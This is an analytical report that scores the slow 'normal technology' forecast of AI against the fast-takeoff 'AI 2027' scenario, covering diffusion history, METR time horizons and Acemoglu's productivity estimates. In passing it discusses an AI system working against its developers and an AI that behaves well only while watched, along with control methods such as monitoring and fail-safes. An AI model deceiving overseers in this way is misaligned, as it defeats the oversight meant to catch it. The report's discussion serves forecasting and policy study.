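# Slow-diffusion and normal-technology forecasts of AI, scored against 2025 and 2026

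## What the slow and fast forecasts say about AI

Most people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) agree that it will matter a great deal, but they disagree about how soon and about whether people will stay in control of it. One camp expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. The other expects AI systems to take over AI research itself within a few years, after which progress would be too fast for governments and firms to adapt. Two groups of authors set out these positions within two weeks of each other in April 2025.

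The fast forecast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), appeared first, on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean came from AI safety research, policy and forecasting. *AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. In October 2027, its leaders must decide what to do about signs that the newest system is working against them. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control.

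The year in the title of *AI 2027* causes some confusion. The group behind it explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely for AI that matches humans in general. Their median dates, by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an early milestone, AI that can do all the coding of a top AI company's best engineer, was 2030. He said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer claims are more likely to come true. A wrong detail therefore counts less against the fast forecast than a failure of the mechanism that drives the story.

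The slow forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. They argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose economic and social effects will take decades to unfold, because products, habits and institutions change more slowly than AI models do. They also think that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs.

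In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A scorer can grade the description and the prediction, though the prescription complicates this a little because some of what they expect depends on governments and firms making the choices they recommend. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

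Narayanan and Kapoor's position is called the normal-technology view. Kokotajlo and colleagues hold the fast-takeoff view, where "takeoff" means the period when AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Four stages from a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide "AI progress" into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion instead of treating it as one quantity. In the slides of a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows one example, AI that writes software, from invention to diffusion.

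Invention is the development of new methods that make AI more capable. Here the invention is the large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and turned out to be able to write working code. Innovation is the development of products that use such a method. Narayanan's example is the AI code editor, a program for writing software in which a language model drafts and changes code on request.

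Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the product, such as when somebody opens the editor and makes a simple app. Diffusion is the slower process in which work, organisations, laws and norms change around the technology until people use it widely and productively. Narayanan's example of diffusion here is "extreme personalization". If that means software made to fit one person instead of a mass market, software firms would have to sell something other than finished programs, and somebody would have to be responsible when an app with only one user loses that user's data.

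Each stage has its own measure. Researchers measure invention with benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, and innovation with uplift studies, which compare how people work with and without an AI tool. Surveys measure adoption, and diffusion ought to show up in economic indicators. A large gain on one measure may come with almost no change on the next. Narayanan illustrates this with a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), while only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. These numbers show the difference between having tried a product and relying on it, but they come from an August 2024 survey and are no guide to 2026.

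Different obstacles also slow each stage. Researchers tend to crowd onto the same popular ideas, which narrows invention. The gap between capability and reliability delays products, since a model that can do a task may still fail at it too often to be useful. Adopters need time to learn and worry about safety. Diffusion takes time because organisations have to reorganise and laws and norms have to adapt.

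The stages also feed back into one another, and the two camps differ most clearly on this point. Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the difference with AlphaZero and Waymo. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human player within hours by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took some twenty years of work, because each version had to drive on real roads before its makers could learn what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work resembles driving, so invention must eventually wait for the experience that adoption provides. In *AI 2027* the decisive progress happens inside one company's data centres, which is closer to the chess case. If AI research can improve itself without much contact with the outside world, slow diffusion elsewhere does little to hold it back.

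### Why electricity paid off late

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories, an example the economic historian Paul David made famous, to support the idea of long gaps between the four stages. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David addressed the puzzle of why measured productivity growth in the industrialised economies had slumped while computers were spreading. He pointed out that electricity had once looked equally disappointing.

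The case rests mainly on the dates of electrification. Inventors had light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884. In 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, by David's figures. Steam still provided around 80% at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity's share passed half only around 1919 and was near 80% in 1929, some 45 years after the first factory motor.

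Productivity growth took just as long to speed up. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, examine growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In American manufacturing, it was less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

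The design of factory buildings held back the gains from electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. The first electric factories kept most of this layout. An electric motor turned a section of the old shafting, which drove a group of machines. Engineers called this arrangement group drive, and it saved some energy but changed little else.

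The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and alter one department without stopping the others. Few owners would tear down a serviceable plant to get these benefits, so most waited until their old factories wore out or investment was cheap enough to build new ones.

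Economists call a technology like this general-purpose. It has many uses and much room for improvement, and its full benefits come only with other changes, in this case new buildings and new ways of organising work. Under the normal-technology view, AI will follow the same course, with firms first adding it to existing routines and only later rebuilding those routines.

The history is weaker evidence for any particular number of years. David and Wright reject a purely technological account of the 1920s. Electricity prices fell sharply in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, partly because utilities had escaped regulation by towns and could build regional networks. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers changed how they hired and kept workers. The forty-odd years therefore reflect American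 politics and labour markets as well as electricity. Evidence from single factories is also thin, because the manuscript records of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification (2025)* fills part of that gap with reports from North Carolina for 1905 to 1926.

Lags may be getting shorter too. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) compares the early effects of steam with those of information and communications technology, and finds the computer-era gains unprecedented in speed and size. AI also has an advantage over the electric motor because a firm with computers and an internet connection can start using it without a new building. Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might even fit itself to existing jobs, where earlier technologies forced jobs to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the related claim that AI is spreading faster than the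 personal computer did by noting that the comparison leaves out hours of use, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account. The electrical case makes a lag likely and shows what would cause it, but not whether AI's lag will be forty years or ten.

### Time horizon and recursive self-improvement

Much of the fast-takeoff argument relies on two terms. The first is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, though the model itself may take minutes or all night. A time horizon should be given with its success rate, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon,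 often by a lot.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on a METR report that horizons on coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. They reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. Their dates are so uncertain partly because they allowed for a gap between METR's tasks and real work.

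The second term, recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. Kokotajlo and colleagues track this loop with a multiplier on the speed of AI research. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This speedup is called AI R&D uplift. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, research is faster but does not keep accelerating, so uplift alone is not recursive self-improvement.

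The runaway case needs each generation of AI to raise the multiplier enough to outpace two drags. The remaining ideas get harder to find, and experiments still need computing power, which AI researchers cannot create. Kokotajlo and colleagues include both drags in their story. Their multiplier reaches about 50 in September 2027, when the company's AI workforce does a year's thinking every week, and they say a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going higher. Narayanan and Kapoor would add a third drag, the need to learn from real-world use.

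### Where capability stood in autumn 2026

By early October 2026 the time horizon had grown too long for METR to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

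Such numbers are consistent with both forecasts. The horizon measures invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is mainly about adoption and diffusion, so a steep curve does not refute it. Slow uptake in 2025 and 2026 does not refute Kokotajlo and colleagues either. In their scenario, the first AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) are unreliable and struggle to find users, and the sharp break from existing trends comes only in 2027. The history of electricity also shows why early evidence is hard to score. An observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, whether or not it later became important.

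This report therefore has to grade the forecasts claim by claim to show which checkable claims have held so far, which have failed, and what the results imply for each camp.

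## The normal-technology forecast and its checkable claims

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. That September, they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) to answer readers they thought had misread the essay. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, restated the view for AI researchers. The core argument stayed the same, but the conditions attached to it changed.

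### A long chain from capability to impact

On this view, benefits and risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The four stages form a long causal chain from a more capable model to a changed society, and individuals, firms and governments can speed up, redirect or stop the process at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them.

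New medicines are the clearest case. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, so even an excellent drug proposed by AI tomorrow would have to go through them. In other fields the obstacle is institutional, as with air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

Software is a less obvious example, because AI has improved so quickly at writing it. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, including testing, maintenance and accountability for what ships. AI speeds up the writing and debugging, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes a share *s* of a job go *k* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. With *s* at one third,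 coding ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.43 times as fast, and instant coding would make it 1.5 times as fast.

That result depends heavily on *s*. If AI also took over most of the deciding and delivering, raising *s* to 0.9, the same tenfold speedup would make the whole job more than five times as fast. Narayanan thinks the human parts of the job are, if anything, growing. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will take over those parts too, so much of the disagreement about software is about the value of *s*.

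Learning also takes time, because organisations never write down much of what their staff know, so AI developers cannot collect it by downloading more text. In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps each organisation, will have to go through its own cycle of trying AI and correcting it. Privacy worries and rules on data sharing keep firms from pooling what they learn. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people. Societies probably will not scale up such experiments quickly for the sake of AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should not.

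One reply is that more general AI will make this tailoring unnecessary. This hope rests on what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", the pattern that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the lesson for methods but reject it for products. They point to the systems that recommend posts on social media, which use increasingly general models but still need business rules, an interface and other parts that can total a million lines of code. That example is weaker now than in April 2025, because coding agents increasingly do this kind of work. The argument is more secure where the limit is a law, a trial or a scarce physical thing than where it is labour that a better AI could supply.

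### Slow impact without a capability wall

Many readers took up the normal-technology view after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had probably misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect impacts to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither one weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. In their April essay they had gone further, saying that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

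"AI as Normal Technology" gives two main reasons for separating capability from impact so sharply. One is that the easier a task is to score, the less it generally resembles what professionals do, so people who watch benchmarks overestimate AI's effect on the economy. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which mostly rewards recalling and applying memorised knowledge, something language models do well. Preparing a legal filing involves judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, so there is no answer key. Automating that work would change the profession most, but it is also the hardest work to test.

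The other reason is that people may not use a capability they already have. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then chose a suitable model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success of product design, which fits their distinction between invention and innovation. It also shows that some barriers to adoption can disappear quickly, since a single menu change removed this one after most of a year.

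Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the claim that powerful enough AI would automate a large part of the economy at once. They argue that when a task is automated, its cost and its value relative to human labour fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which does not exist today. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all economically valuable work, what counts as AGI keeps changing as automation changes which work is valuable. *AGI is not a milestone*, their follow-up essay from May 2025, argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

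The normal-technology forecast is compatible with very wide use of AI. Narayanan predicts in his talk slides that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet already does. He adds that the internet had only small effects on productivity, ruined some professions and helped workers in the vast majority of jobs, and that even this took a few decades. A survey showing that most office workers use a chatbot would therefore not refute him.

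### Seven checkable claims

1. AI's transformative effects will take decades. In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They name no end year.

2. Slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. In the same essay they wrote of the cycle between building products and spreading them: "In safety-critical applications, this feedback loop is always slow". The word "always" sets no time limit.

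3. The world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025. Asked by the group behind *AI 2027* what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered, as they reported on 9 September 2025, "pretty much like the world in 2025". The horizon is 2027.

4. AI will not beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The wording from April 2025 is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They attach no date.

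5. AI will not beat trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". They extend the forecasting prediction to this task in the same passage, again without a date.

6. Automation of AI development will rise gradually. The April essay calls this more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". It has no stated horizon.

7. People can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that such control "is not only possible, it doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that it needs no scientific breakthroughs. They give no date.

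Only the claim about 2027 can be checked soon, and it is also the vaguest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which features of the world should stay the same or how much change would be too much. They also say that AI's social effects over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if models stop improving, and they note that AI companions and the mental-health problems known as "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. They probably expect surprises of this size but no upheaval like the one in *AI 2027*. Someone who lost a job to AI in 2026 might reasonably disagree that the world had stayed mostly the same.

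The forecasting and persuasion claims are hard to score for a different reason. They come from the part of the essay about a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today", so they cover future systems as well as those of 2025. One clear case of AI doing meaningfully better would refute either claim at any time, but years without such a case would only make the claim more plausible.

### What would count against the claims

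The number of professionals who use AI is a poor test of the forecast for high-consequence tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included low-risk uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of even this use, since an unreliable tool can still catch mistakes. A serious counterexample would be doctors handing decisions over to AI quickly and on a large scale, but Narayanan and Kapoor think malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device rules will prevent that.

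"AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) names adoption in consequential tasks as a key measure to watch, because fast adoption would leave regulators too little time to act. The essay had found no rapid adoption of this kind, even where no regulation stood in the way. It excludes military AI because that involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a large omission for a claim about errors with serious consequences, and it means that rapid military adoption would not refute the forecast.

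Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecasting claim on a contrast with chess, where a machine wins by calculating far more than any person can and a human partner adds almost nothing. They think few real tasks are like this. They argue that elections contain a large "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that remains however well anyone reasons, and that trained people are already close to that limit, so more calculation would improve forecasts very little.

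Scott Alexander objected that evolution never pushed people to become the best possible forecasters, so it would be strange if they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit they mean is not biological. It moves as polls and training improve, and the people they have in mind use data and tools that early humans lacked. They add that advances in AI can improve the performance of both sides in the comparison. This makes the reply coherent but the claim harder to test. If a team of forecasters uses a language model to draft its estimates, a scorer must decide whether that is still a human team with "simple automated tools", and the original wording suggests that it is not.

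The persuasion prediction covers only attempts to get people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which language models tried to persuade people. Some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing to lose, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. Such results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous. An AI that changes opinions, or raises more money for a good cause than a person can, would therefore not refute the prediction. The self-interest condition keeps the prediction close to the harm that worries people, but a decisive experiment would be hard to run ethically. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that both predictions need more precision, for example about how much to allow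 for people's limited patience or poor calibration (how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right).

"AI as Normal Technology" hedges its claim about AI development, saying only that gradual automation is "more likely". It argues that developers already rely heavily on AI, so no clear line separates the present from a self-improving future. It also allows that recursive self-improvement in methods might be possible and might speed up methods without bound. A steep but smooth rise in the share of AI research done by AI systems would fit the claim, even if the rise were much faster than the paper expected. A visible break, after which progress follows a different curve, would count against it.

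### Why they think control is feasible

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety should not rely mainly on alignment, which most safety researchers have treated as central. They argue that a model nobody can misuse is as impossible to build as a computer nobody can misuse. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing campaign from a scam. They favour defences outside the model, such as email filters, browser protections and hardened infrastructure, and expect these to also limit damage from AI systems that act against their users' intentions.

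"AI as Normal Technology" uses "control" to mean the range of methods between trusting a model completely and having a person approve every action. It rejects human approval of every action because people either end up approving without checking, or the product loses out to a less safe competitor. The methods it covers include audits before deployment, live monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and fail-safes that put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. Engineers can also give an AI system the least access it needs, make its actions reversible, and use a simpler, more reliable system to monitor a more capable one.

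"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Its example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. The paper also argues that systems that misunderstand instructions will be rejected long before anyone lets them make important decisions. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be shut down immediately if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips.

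This argument covers the ordinary case well, but it assumes that an AI system gets significant power only after a period of supervised use. A system could do damage before then, while its developer is still testing it, or it could get through the supervised period by behaving well only while people watch. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and argue that developers have the advantage because they can inspect a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. They also concede that markets would offer little protection if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, since the company might go out of business only after the harm was done. Their remedy is to keep power dispersed.

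### Why they give no scenarios or probabilities

The *AI 2027* team pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035, 2045 or whichever year they expected it to have changed, and saw the lack of an answer as a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to someone who already expects AI to drive events on its own. They think people and institutions choose among very different futures, one of which could resemble *AI 2027*, so their thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

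They add that technology is easier to predict than its effects on society. They call the technology predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. In their original essay, they compare themselves to observers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

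Narayanan and Kapoor refuse on principle to give probabilities. They think a good estimate needs either a record of similar past events, such as car accidents for an insurer, or an exact model, such as the rules of poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their numbers often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case in a July 2024 essay, which argued that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. They also distinguish risks that research may show to be zero from risks, such as nuclear war, that it can't. They put catastrophic misalignment in the first group, along with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question.

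The objection to invented precision is fair, but forecasts without probabilities are harder to score, because nobody can tell whether a claim's failure would be a 5% event or a 40% one. Narayanan and Kapoor are focusing on measurement instead. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They note that the two camps disagree even about observable facts, such as how fast people are adopting AI, and think better data should come before more forecasts.

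### Where they say they could be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They say each view is a connected account of how technology affects the world, and a mixture risks contradicting itself. They conclude that "it is more likely that we will be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". In a footnote they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

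They also call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", because anyone who accepts the causal chain accepts the thesis, whatever effects AI has. That description is hard to reconcile with the confident claims about persuasion and control. The thesis is also difficult to grade, since the chain could hold even if every dated prediction attached to it failed.

Judging the whole forecast wrong at once is also hard to square with their statement that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and doubt the other. AI could spread slowly and still be hard to control, or it could be easy to control and still change the economy quickly. Readers who run companies seem to have liked the economic half most. The claims about decades, high-consequence tasks and 2027 need a separate grade from the claim about control.

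### The July 2026 restatement

In his keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. The same concession had been a footnote in September 2025. In April 2025, the argument was supposed to hold however fast methods progressed.

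Narayanan's view of how close AI is to self-improvement had also changed. In September 2025 he and Kapoor described the AI community as "nowhere close" to it. In the keynote, he took companies' stated plans to reach it seriously, called it achievable in the lab, and considered what would follow if it happened within a year. He still says he is not losing sleep over it, because it would not by itself put everyone out of work.

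Narayanan supports this by separating four kinds of progress that people tend to conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. Even self-improvement could mean very different things. In a modest version, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which resembles the automated tuning that engineers have used for years. In an ambitious version, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to bring large gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, but not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He presents his ideas about AI creativity as hypotheses that need evidence.

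He is more confident about superintelligence. Some tasks, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can overcome. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already near the limit. In other tasks, he says, knowledge and tools limit people more than biology does, and AI is one of those tools. He therefore thinks the contest that matters is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and that people can win it.

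The timing of economic change became slightly more definite. Narayanan says that diffusion, which he now calls adaptation, takes decades and "has not really started yet", even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He expects AI to reshape work within "a couple of decades", and thinks it would do so even if models stopped improving, because the obstacles lie in reliability, integration, unwritten knowledge and regulation. A forecast of roughly twenty years is easier to check than one of "decades", but it still can't be checked for many years.

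The "unless and until" condition could be an exemption, which would let Narayanan say after any upheaval that his framework was never meant for such a case, or a concession that marks the point at which the fast-takeoff view would have won. The rest of the keynote supports the second reading, because he goes on to predict that self-improvement in the lab would not cause sudden mass unemployment. If a company reached it and jobs changed only slowly, that would be strong evidence for him, and a rapid collapse in employment would be strong evidence against him. But both camps would first have to agree that the company had built recursive self-improvement, and the two ends of his scale leave plenty of room to disagree.

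Narayanan was also less relaxed about control. He thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire staff would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He says preventing it will need policy and politics, and that "it's going to be hard". In September 2025 he and Kapoor had said that control did not seem particularly hard. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one was about engineering and the later one about political will, but a grader has to choose which difficulty to measure.

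## Slow forecasts from economists, expert panels and AI critics

Narayanan and Kapoor attach few dates and no probabilities to their forecast. Others who expect AI's effects to come slowly have given numbers. Some of them doubt that AI systems will soon be good enough, while others mainly doubt that firms will use good systems quickly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked, reports the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work, but a gap of 69 years is hard to take literally. RAND's reviewers note that rewording a question can move such dates by 10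 to 15 years. The two medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous survey.

### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, step by step

Daron Acemoglu is an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year.

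He relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology works by making particular tasks cheaper, the gain to the economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. A tool that cut costs by a tenth on work making up a twentieth of GDP would therefore add half a percent. Acemoglu needs four inputs to apply this to AI:

gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

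For the first input, Acemoglu used a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do, including with software that did not exist yet. He kept only the tasks that AI could do more than half of, weighted them by wages, and arrived at 20% of the economy.

Automating a task that AI could do may still cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that automation would save money on 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images). Acemoglu applied that 23% to all exposed tasks because he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. He concedes in a footnote that this is not harmless. Multiplying the exposed share, 0.20, by 0.23 gives 4.6% of the economy.

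The saving comes from two experiments. People who used ChatGPT for short professional writing tasks finished 40% faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant handled queries about 14% faster, for an average of 27%. In a third experiment, programmers finished a coding task 55.8% faster, but he left it out because the task was well defined and the tool had been trained on a lot of similar code. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The forecast is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%.

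Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn, with clear steps and a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client has neither. He classes about 27% of the exposed work as hard for AI to learn and assumes a labour saving of 7% there, roughly a quarter of the saving on easy work, which lowers the total to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative. Allowing for extra investment, he expects GDP to be 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years, or up to about 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation.

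### Which input moves the answer most

Acemoglu's formula only multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the forecast. How much each input matters therefore depends on how far it could plausibly be from his choice. Adding the programming experiment raises his forecast to 0.89%. If cheaper computing made 30% of exposed tasks worth automating, the forecast would rise to about 0.9%. He says that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the forecast much.

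In *AI and Growth* (2024), the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into the formula Acemoglu used and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The last column below shows the result of changing one of his inputs at a time to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
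| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Result with all four inputs | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of exposed tasks matters most, and the two sides' figures for it are the least comparable. The 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that a share of tasks roughly equals a share of GDP. Some of the tenfold gap therefore comes from different definitions.

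The disagreement over what is worth automating is more substantive. Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu's 23% reflects today's costs, and that holding it fixed assumes AI gets no cheaper for a decade. They assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. Acemoglu had considered that rate of decline but left it out of his main estimate, because automating a task also takes programmers and data, which don't get cheaper as quickly. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's at the bottom of that range.

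Aghion and Bunel make a second estimate from history. If AI matched the electrical boom of the 1920s in Europe, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s, by 0.8 points. They accept a lag of about thirty years between invention and payoff, but they count from the machine learning of the 1990s, so they expect the payoff soon. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put it in the 2050s, so the electricity comparison can support very different dates. Published forecasts vary even more than these two growth estimates. A comparison table in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists Acemoglu at 0.07% and economists at the Bank for International Settlements at 2.5%.

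The larger objection is that the formula omits AI's effect on scientific research. Acemoglu sets this aside in one sentence, on the grounds that large advances of this sort are unlikely within ten years. The online essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest problem, because the paper claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but omits the most important channels. The essay argues, for example, that productivity growth could double if more research fields came to rely on heavy computing. The fast-takeoff view depends on faster research, so the 0.66% estimate rests on the assumption that this view is wrong for the decade and is not evidence against it. Acemoglu also ignores the cost of reorganising firms, which would lower his estimate, and cites earlier work suggesting that gains from digital technology can stay flat for twenty years.

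### The same number two years later

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to about 2034, so nobody can score the total yet. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune in June that Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he called the figure "no more than a guesstimate" in an essay explaining how he had reached the forecast.

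Inc. Russia, which covered the same essay, reports that he concedes AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He keeps the forecast because there are still few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. This is partly fair, since the 20% already allowed for better software. But if capabilities exceeded expectations and the formula still gives the same answer, some other input must be lower, and the reason for one input has changed. In 2024 the share worth automating came from a study of computer vision costs. In the 2026 account, about a quarter of the exposed work gets automated in ten years, on the grounds that electricity and computers also spread slowly. This newer argument is about diffusion and is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

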